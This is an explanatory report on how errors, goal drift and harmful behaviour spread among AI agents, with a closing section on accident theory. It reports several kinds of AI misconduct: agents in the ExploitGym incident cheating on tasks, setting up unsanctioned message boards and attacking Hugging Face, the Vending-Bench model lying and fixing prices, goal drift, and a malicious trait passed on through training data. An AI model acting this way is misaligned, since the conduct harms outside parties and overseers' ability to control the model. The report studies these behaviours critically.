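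The study reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised groups and 4.4 for centralised ones. These numbers are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra computation caused by coordination failures. They don't show how many times more wrong answers the groups gave than a single agent. The study measures that separately by dividing the group's error rate by a single agent's, which gives about 1.1 to 1.3. The last column of the table shows this ratio, calculated from the study's average success rates.

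| Arrangement | Who reads whom | Extra-work factor | Tasks completed | Error rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Nobody | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | Nobody, and the outputs are simply joined | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Everyone, over several rounds of debate | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | A coordinator and its workers | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
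| Hybrid | A coordinator, its workers and some pairs of workers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, while the other groups did about as well as one agent. The highest factor, for independent agents, also can't reflect errors passing between agents, because these agents never see each other's work and their mistakes go straight into the joined output. They also have the most extra work from failed coordination, which is odd because the study recorded no coordination failures among them under its own classification.

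Kim, Gu and colleagues then used a regression to test which of 19 quantities helped predict success. Error amplification was not a significant predictor on its own (p = 0.658). If it had no effect, chance would produce a link at least this strong about two-thirds of the time. Its combination with the number of tools was not significant either (p = 0.332).

The regression found an interaction between error amplification and a single agent's success rate (p = 0.022), which suggests that amplification does more damage on tasks that one agent already handles well. But this result was not among the three that remained significant after correcting for testing 19 quantities at once. The regression also assigned each arrangement of agents one amplification factor for all tasks. This left only five different values, so it could hardly separate amplification from the other differences between arrangements.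 The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that amplification is harmless.

The type of task mattered more than the arrangement. In financial analysis, centralised groups scored 80.8% higher than single agents, because different agents could study news, official filings and operations at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, they scored 50.3% lower. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps, but the groups divided this short sequence into separate jobs and used much of their computing budget on messages.

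### Failures without a false claim

Many failures in groups of agents don't begin with a false statement. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more than 1,600 records of such groups at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to the summary by Xie and colleagues, these fall into three groups:

- faults in the system's design, often ambiguous instructions or poor division of the work
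- misalignment between agents, which here means working at cross purposes rather than pursuing a wrong target
- failures to verify the result.

Contagion models mainly address the second group, and only part of it. Xie and colleagues mention a system in which parallel travel bookings conflicted after an airline cancelled a flight. The system could not check all the bookings together or undo them. Every message in such a case could be true, and a measure of how false claims spread would then miss the failure.

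### When agents weaken errors

Some chains of agents reduce hallucinations. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three agents answer in turn on subjects such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original request and all earlier answers. Over 500 runs, the researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 (supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a language model as judge. In chains of three, the average score fell by about a third, from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

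Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so later agents may have removed some true statements along with the unsupported ones. The scoring could reward these removals, because part of it treats a claim as unsupported if nothing in the list of reference facts resembles it closely enough. A true but unlisted detail would then raise the hallucination score, and an agent that left it out would appear to have corrected a hallucination. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that every handoff makes errors worse.

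The difference from the financial chain probably comes from what the later agents could check. A model has learned a good deal about photosynthesis and can notice a strange claim about it, but it can't know a company's sales unless it sees the accounts. An agent deciding on benefits has much the same problem, since it can't learn from its training what a particular claimant earned in March.

Agents also made fewer errors in the scaling study when they checked each other's work. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that groups with a coordinator or rounds of debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Independent agents made 4.6% more. Centralised groups were especially good at avoiding omissions, where an agent forgets something established earlier. Hybrid groups accumulated more numerical errors than single agents, because rounding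 mistakes spread through their additional connections. Making fewer factual errors did not help agents complete many more tasks, however, perhaps because checking used computing they needed for the work itself.

An agent that reads another's answer can do harm as well as good. It may pass on a wrong answer, correct it, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let p be the chance that it leaves a wrong answer wrong, and q the chance that it spoils a right one. If a share e of the incoming answers is wrong, the share of wrong answers it sends out is

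e′ = pe + q(1 − e)

An agent that reviews another agent's work can reduce a high error rate but increase a low one. Suppose the reviewer passes on 60% of the errors it receives (p = 0.6) and introduces errors into 5% of correct inputs (q = 0.05). An incoming error rate of 30% then falls to 21.5%, but an incoming rate of 5% rises to 7.75%. If every agent in a long chain has these two rates, the error rate approaches q/(1 − p + q), or about 11%, wherever it starts.

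This may partly explain why Kim, Gu and colleagues found little or no benefit from extra agents once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. They attribute the limit mainly to coordination overhead. Either way, an agency can't assume that adding a reviewer to an accurate system will make it more accurate.

### Estimating the risk in a particular answer

Earlier models of inherited risk could only add to it. If an upstream agent was more likely to be wrong, the estimated risk for the next agent could stay the same or rise, but never fall. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for correction too. Their program reads a completed exchange between two agents and estimates two effects on the receiver's risk: c if the sender was right, and w if it was wrong. It doesn't know which is the case, so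 it weights them by r, the sender's estimated risk:

receiver's log-odds of error = local log-odds + (1 − r)c + rw

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error. Suppose the receiver's own answer suggests a 20% risk, the sender has a 30% risk, and c is −0.5. If the exchange suggests that the receiver simply accepted the sender's answer, w might be 1.5, giving an estimated risk of about 22%. If it suggests that the receiver would have caught a mistake, w might be −1, giving about 12%.

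Ganguly and colleagues tested this on groups of four small agents that answered mathematics, medical and general questions. They measured how often the program assigned a higher risk to a wrong answer than to a right one, where guessing scores 0.5. On average, their method scored about 0.05 higher than an established one. Scores ranged from around 0.5 on medical questions with the smallest model to almost 0.9 on mathematics with the largest. The program needs the receiver's finished answer, so it can help staff choose which decisions to review but can't forecast how a new system will behave.

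### Predicting spread from tests of single agents

To forecast an error's effect, engineers need measurements they can make before they know the final answers. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run the same question twice, once with a planted error and once without. They measure how much the error changes the text each agent receives and the text it sends. Their model, REPA, uses these local measurements to predict the change in the group's final answer.

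In a simplified version of the model with one kind of error, suppose the first agent in a chain passes on 80% of any change in its input, the second passes on 50%, and the third amplifies the change by 20%. The predicted effect on the final answer is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.48 of the original change. If an error can reach the final answer by several routes, the model adds up their effects. Because it follows each route to its end, it gives a sensible result for a one-way chain, unlike the criterion based on ρ.

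Yu and colleagues tested the model with six arrangements of agents and three language models, and built a set of 1,500 questions on ten subjects and reasoning tasks. Predicted and measured sensitivity to errors had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the model ranked the test conditions perfectly. A direct regression reached only 0.47. So researchers can learn a good deal about which arrangements are most sensitive to an error by testing individual agents.

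A correct order doesn't give the number of failures, though. Yu and colleagues measure how much a planted error changes the answer, not how likely the answer is to be wrong. They also report that giving retrieved evidence to the agent they selected with their model raised accuracy by 19 percentage points and increased the amount of text processed by 16%. But the comparison groups retrieved nothing, so giving the evidence to any agent would probably have produced some of that gain.

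### From small groups to deployed systems

Most of these experiments used two to five agents on short tasks with known answers. Ganguly and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The scaling study is closer to real work, with office tasks, software repairs and up to nine agents in some tests. But its strongest models date from 2025, and its trials averaged only about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning.

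Real systems may correct fewer errors than the experiments suggest. Researchers plant errors so that they know what to look for, but a planted error may be easier to catch because it contradicts what the next agent's model has learned. A model's own mistake is harder to catch because similar models often share it. Deployed systems also store their results, whereas in most of these experiments an error disappears when the task ends. In a benefits agency, a false second job would stay in the claimant's record, and each new agent that handled the case would read it. Each agent might be likely to leave the error out of its own work, but none would remove it from the record.

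Other differences favour real systems. An agency can require agents to exchange figures in fixed fields instead of prose, check them against tax records, and have staff review unusual cases. Newer models may also be better at noticing contradictions. None of the experiments shows how these advantages and disadvantages balance out over months of operation.

The results suggest that comparisons between designs carry over better than absolute numbers. Kim, Gu and colleagues' model could predict the best arrangement for 87% of held-out test cases, but it had trouble predicting actual success rates on a type of task it had not seen. An agency could use similar tests to choose between two ways of connecting its agents, but it could not use a β of 0.37, measured in five agents repeating a codeword, to calculate how many of its claimants will lose their benefits.

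## Do AI agents keep to their goals over long runs, and does drift spread?

Most of those groups of agents finished within a few rounds of messages, but an agent in the benefits agency's appeals component might work for months, with a growing record of its own decisions in its context and steady messages from people who want something other than what it was told to do. Goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal, is harder to spot than a wrong figure because each step may differ only slightly from the last.

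### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a test in which a language model manages the investments of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The model's standing instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each simulated quarter, the model receives new prices and buys or sells stocks. One group of stocks serves the assigned goal and the other serves a competing goal, such as profit, so the model can't satisfy both.

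The model comes under pressure from the messages it receives, though none of them is an instruction to abandon its goal. Stakeholders complain about the fund's direction, news stories praise its rivals, and colleagues ask distracting technical questions. Once the model starts to move away from its goal, further articles praise the change.

The researchers compare each run with a baseline run without pressure:

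drift = φ_b − φ_e

Here φ is the share of the available money invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal, in the baseline run (b) and the test run (e). If a model puts 80% of the money into those stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score is 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 over 30 steps. When the instructions only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. Adding a reminder that the goal was the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

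Some of this may not have been drift. A human manager might reasonably change course after repeated complaints from investors, and the shorter instructions didn't say to ignore those complaints. Clearer instructions removed most of the effect, so ambiguity probably explains a good part of it.

In a harder version, the model first pursued profit as a temporary step, for up to 64 quarters, and then had to return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought fewer of the right stocks than in its baseline, although in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of the wrong ones.

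All four models were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. After its instructions change, an appeals agent with the same weakness might decide new cases correctly but leave its earlier wrong decisions in place.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. This produced little drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of random replies, which suggests that models imitate their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. They also advise against using the test to compare newer models, because it is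 too easy for them.

### Taking over another agent's work

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, released in 2025. All of them kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for another ten steps.

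They used a score that can recover:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right − wrong) / total

A portfolio with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. A model that takes over a bad portfolio can bring the score back to 0 by selling the wrong stocks and buying the right ones.

| Model | Working alone | Continuing GPT-4o mini's run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Almost no drift | Returned to the assigned goal |
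| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, versions that reason before acting | Almost no drift | Usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly |
| Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash | Almost no drift | Adopted the drift and generally increased it |

When the inherited run also included a change of goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones that GPT-4o mini had bought.

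Suppose an agency replaces an appeals agent partway through its work, after the agent has begun closing files without checking them. If the new agent starts from the old one's case log, it may continue the practice, even if it would have handled a fresh caseload correctly. The agency would not discover this if it tested the new agent only on fresh cases.

Changing an agent's instructions may not be enough to change its goal. Menon and colleagues edited models' standing instructions after 15 steps to reverse the goal they had been given. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal.

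Inherited drift may not be widespread. The ten-step takeover experiment used a single run by GPT-4o mini, and results varied a lot between attempts. Clearer instructions also helped GPT-5-mini considerably. In a simulated emergency department, most models recovered quickly from inherited drift, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift in the pressure test. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task, which only required putting patients in order, may explain the difference.

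The emergency department also shows that a low drift score isn't always good. The assigned goal was to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, and the pressure came from administrators' messages and the deaths of critically ill patients. An agent with no drift would leave an uninsured patient to die while it admitted an insured patient with a minor complaint.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

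Ordinary errors can also persist through imitation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a task that needs no planning. The model has a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete half the time is then

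H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Small improvements in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible. But Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, was almost perfect on the first step and still fell below a 50% chance of a clean run within 15 turns. Its accuracy per turn was falling as the task went on.

The researchers tested whether the model's own errors were to blame by inserting made-up histories into its context. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong answers. Length alone had largely stopped reducing accuracy in very large models, but they still made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes.

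A simplified model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model errs on a share e₀ of steps when its history is clean, and that a history of errors adds k times the share of past answers that were wrong. Over a long run, the error rate settles at

e = e₀ / (1 − k)

If e₀ is 2%, the error rate is 4% when k is 0.5 and 10% when k is 0.8. A short test with a clean history would measure only the 2% rate.

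Qwen3 models that reason before answering avoided this effect. They were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their history was right or entirely wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models' training rewarded success rather than a plausible continuation of the text, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns made those turns less influential. Deleting old turns helped models that don't reason, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

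Most advanced agents now reason before they act, so this type of error may be less common than it was in 2025. The adding task is also much simpler than office work, although the same effect appeared in more realistic agent tests. Reasoning doesn't always stop an agent from continuing a wrong course of action. In the trading test, the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited some drift even though they usually identified the right goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered fully.

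### Running a business for a simulated year

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models manage a simulated vending machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. The model starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best, finishing with about $2,200 on average compared with $844 for a human tester, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

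Many failures began with a small misunderstanding, such as assuming that an order had arrived when it was still on its way. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then treated the continuing daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Breakdowns didn't coincide with the models' context filling up, which fits Arike and colleagues' finding that length isn't the main cause.

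In a revised version of the test, Claude Opus 4.6 kept to its goal for a full simulated year, but the goal didn't include dealing honestly with customers. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reported in February 2026 that the model was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance and ended the year with about $8,000 on average. It told a customer that it would send a refund and then didn't, lied to suppliers, and fixed prices with competing agents.

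### The half-life of an agent

It would be useful to know how an agent's chance of success falls as its task gets longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would take, which can differ greatly from the time the agent takes.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. Long tasks would then be hard mainly because they give an agent more chances to fail. The success rate falls by half with each additional half-life h:

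S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for the task length at which success is 80% gives

t = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32h

so an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time should complete 5.2-hour tasks 80% of the time. It should manage 2.4-hour tasks 90% of the time, but only 14-minute tasks 99% of the time.

METR's estimates for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, don't quite fit the half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard rate. METR (2026) gives it a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3.1 hours at 80%, well below the 5.2 hours that the half-life model predicts. Earlier models showed a similar gap. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts about three times.

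One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task proceeds. Analysts have modelled this with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale and κ sets how the hazard changes. A κ of 1 gives the constant hazard, and a lower value gives a falling one. METR's two readings for Mythos Preview imply a κ of about 0.69, which lies within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that one later analysis found for leading models. Ord has since changed his mind and concluded that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

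But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which quotes that conclusion, argues that the curves can't support it. The curves combine many tasks, and a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4.5 hours on half of all tasks and 125 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate would be 50% at 16 hours and 80% at about 3.1 hours, which matches both readings.

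If the hazard really falls, an agent that has worked well for a day deserves more trust on the second day. If the agency has simply given it an easy task, a good first day is evidence about the task but doesn't mean the agent has become more reliable. The agency could distinguish these explanations by running the same task many times and recording when each attempt fails.

The gap for Mythos Preview is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and "at least 16 hours" is only a lower limit. If the true figure is higher, the gap is wider. The 80% figure is well inside the range that METR can test, but both figures come from one fitted curve, so errors in measuring the longest tasks can affect both.

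A benefits agency can't accept failure in one case out of five, so even a precise 80% horizon would not be enough. The original METR study could not confidently measure horizons at 95%, and extrapolation is little help. The Weibull curve and the mixture of tasks both fit METR's measurements, but at a 99% success rate the first gives a horizon of about 2 minutes and the second about 8. Time horizons also combine all failures, so they don't show how many agents drifted from their goal and how many just made a mistake.

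### Traits that pass through training data

An agent that takes over a run that has drifted can at least see what its predecessor did, but a model can also acquire a trait from training data with no detectable sign of it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a teacher model and a student model that started out identical.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers in the required format, then trained a student model on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and about 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

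A harmful trait passed from teacher to student in the same way. Earlier training on insecure code had made the teacher give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

The explanation lies in the models' shared starting point. Suppose the teacher has changed its internal weights by a small amount Δ_T. For any given input, its output then changes by about JΔ_T, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reproduce the teacher's output by reducing the squared difference, its first small step is proportional to

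Δ_S = JᵀJΔ_T

Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the input. Training on numbers can therefore move the student towards the teacher's preferences among animals. If the student and teacher start from different points, their Js differ and the argument no longer holds.

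The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Traits generally failed to pass between models built on different base models, but they did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights. Showing a model the numbers without training it on them had no effect. A benefits agency's agents therefore can't pass traits to each other this way by exchanging messages.

If an agency trains next year's model on the output of this year's, and both use the same base model, a bias in the old model could pass to the new one even if staff read every training record and found nothing wrong. Using a different base model should prevent this, although the new model could still learn from visibly wrong decisions in the records.

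It is unclear how much subliminal learning matters in practice. The mathematics covers only a small training step and doesn't establish how far the student moves. Cloud and colleagues trained students on large amounts of output from a single teacher with a strong trait, whereas an agency would probably mix data from several sources. The experiments are still good evidence that reading training data isn't enough to find every problem in it.

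### The spread of an attack in July 2026

Behaviour spread among AI agents during an OpenAI evaluation called ExploitGym, where the task is to break into a piece of software using a specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how hundreds of agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

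OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Errors in the test make about 30–40% of its targets impossible to break into through the specified flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other.

On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted there, the number doubling about every half hour. Growth then slowed, with 76 agents having posted after six hours, but it picked up again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

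Agents passed on projects as well as information. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent took over the first one's research into cheating and assigned work to hundreds of others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the new agent.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that research. Early on 11 July, one agent posted that it had found a way to obtain files from the company, and another repeated the method and shared it. Within hours, participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90%. The investigators calculated the higher figure from 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 700 agents took part in total.

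Most had a reason connected with their own task. The investigators had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Some agents gave several reasons, and the main ones were:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that would score their work, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
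| Obtaining shared computing resources or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent assigned to break into a program switched to obtaining a passing score by any means, then to studying the scoring program, and finally to attacking an outside company that might have information about it. Each new aim served the previous one. This resembles the goal-switching test, in which an intermediate aim replaces the original one.

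Some agents also gave up their own chances for the sake of the group. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment, then wrote "Sacrifice rational" after others urged it on. It had also concluded that it would probably fail its own task, so it may have thought it had little to lose.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to take part, but ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

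Restraint occasionally spread through the board too. One agent wanted to email a researcher to request access to a private dataset and asked the others for consent. Another agent, which had probably joined the attack itself, vetoed the email, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the first agent complied.

### Contagion or a shared tendency?

Hundreds of agents did the same thing, but they may not have learned it from each other. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar impossible tasks and might have started cheating without reading each other's messages, which would be a common-cause failure.

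There is good evidence that the agents shared a tendency to set up their own communication channels. Other agents had set up a separate board five hours before the main one, apparently independently. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes without any connection to each other. In a post summarising the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI has described agents using unsanctioned boards during training since May. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might have led them to treat requests on the board as instructions.

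But a shared tendency can't easily explain the timing of the attack. Agents had spent days on other projects, and hundreds switched to Hugging Face within hours of seeing a method that worked. They also copied harmless habits. For example, one agent opened a mailbox about seven minutes after another had created one. Most likely, the agents already tended to cheat and cooperate, and the board gave them a common target and the means to reach it.

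The 90% figure applies only to agents already active on a board devoted largely to cheating. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were no more than 6% of them. The investigators had records only for agents that had used the board, so they couldn't tell how many others saw a chance to join and ignored it.

Wijk and colleagues also had limited time and access. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though copies of the same model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They did not check its classification of the agents' reasons in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what led to its behaviour.

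OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

A controlled experiment could help show whether attacks spread from agent to agent or came from a tendency the agents shared. Researchers would give two groups of copies of the same model the same tasks, let only one group use a message board, and count how many in each group attacked an outside target. For now they can't do this with the main model from July, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access.

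## Can a system do harm when every part works as designed?

A system can do harm even when every component does what its designer intended, unlike most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had abandoned their assigned tasks. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology book above $23 million, which neither seller wanted, even though both programs were working as designed.

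### The $23 million book

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes how a researcher in his laboratory went to buy the out-of-print book *The Making of a Fly*. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen watched the prices for more than a week and worked out the sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

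Each rule makes sense by itself. The first keeps profnath's price just below its competitor's. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook used the second because it didn't own the book. A cautious buyer might pay extra for bordeebook's long record of satisfied customers, and bordeebook could then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

Together, the two rules multiplied the price in every round by

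0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The two programs form a feedback loop, because each one's output is the other's input. A loop's gain is the factor by which one trip around it multiplies a change. With a gain of G, the price after n rounds is the starting price times Gⁿ, so the price shrinks if G is below 1 and grows without limit if G is above 1.

At a gain of 1.268, the price doubles about every three days and would take 51 days to climb from $135 to the peak of $23,698,655.93. The last eight rounds raised it from $3.5 million to that peak. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed, dropping to $134.97.

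Bordeebook's large markup made the price rise quickly, but with profnath's rule in place, any markup above 0.17% would have given a gain above 1 and made the price rise. A markup of 1% would have doubled the price every 84 days. Neither seller could have found the problem by testing its own program against fixed prices, because the gain depends on both programs. A simple price cap in either program would have stopped the rise.

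### Normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of unforeseen interactions, which he set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, traces the accident to four failures. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, and three had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Together, the failures gave the operators readings that were correct but misleading. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and more than half of the reactor's core melted.

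Perrow's theory rests on two properties of systems. A system has complex interactions if its components can affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another with little delay, slack or chance to substitute something else.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, aircraft |
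| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, welfare agencies |

Perrow argues that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He calls such accidents normal because they are built into the system, although they may be very rare. He concludes that society should abandon, shrink or thoroughly redesign those systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

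Perrow put welfare agencies in the safer, loosely coupled half of his chart. A clerk who finds an odd figure can wait, telephone an employer or ask a colleague. Automation can remove that slack, as Robodebt did. When an agency's programs act on each other's output within seconds, the agency is coupled more like a power station than like the welfare offices of 1984.

The theory also implies a dilemma for managers. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is little time and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But when interactions are complex, only the people closest to a strange event can work out what is happening, so they need to use their own judgement. Perrow thought that an organisation might be unable to have both central control and local judgement.

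Perrow excludes the Challenger explosion, the Bhopal gas leak and Chernobyl from his theory of normal accidents because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each. By that standard, Robodebt wasn't a normal accident either, since government lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began.

### The high-reliability school

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others were more hopeful. They studied organisations that did dangerous work for long periods with few accidents, including American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog post about this school of research, Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe summarised its advice in five maxims: look for weak signals of trouble, avoid simplifying too much, stay close to daily operations, be ready to recover, and defer to expertise.

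Aircraft carriers have a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. This seems to offer a way out of Perrow's dilemma, but Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the sailor can't order a landing, only stop one. In peacetime, an aborted landing also does little harm. Letting people take other kinds of action on their own may cause accidents when nobody can see how their separate decisions will combine.

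The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school, but Sagan uncovered previously unknown near-accidents. *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract on this research, gives three reasons for pessimism: extra safety devices often introduced hidden ways for several devices to fail together, failures spread quickly, and people's loyalty to their own part of the organisation kept them from learning from mistakes. Perrow reports that Sagan found the high-reliability theory inadequate.

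Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the same near-accidents could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its safeguards worked. If there were 30 near-accidents and each had a 10% chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of escaping all 30 would be only 4%. At 1% each it would be 74%, and at 0.1% it would be 97%. The absence of a disaster is therefore evidence against the highest risk estimates, but it doesn't show whether the system was moderately dangerous or very safe.

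Leveson and colleagues criticise both schools. They object to Perrow's theory because aircraft have a very low accident rate despite being in the highest-risk corner of his chart, while mining is dangerous despite its simpler interactions. Perrow can fairly answer that his theory predicts only one type of accident, and he attributes most deaths in mines to ordinary component failures. A more damaging objection is that he admitted he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. If so, the chart can't also serve as evidence that tight coupling causes them.

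Critics of the high-reliability school argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. The ground stop of November 2026 fits this account, because the aircraft already in the air had enough room and time to land after the network failed.

### Accidents without a broken part

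Nancy Leveson, who had helped test whether independently written programs fail independently, offers an alternative to both theories. Her *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) illustrates it with an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water. The plant's managers had told the programmers that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its controls as they were.

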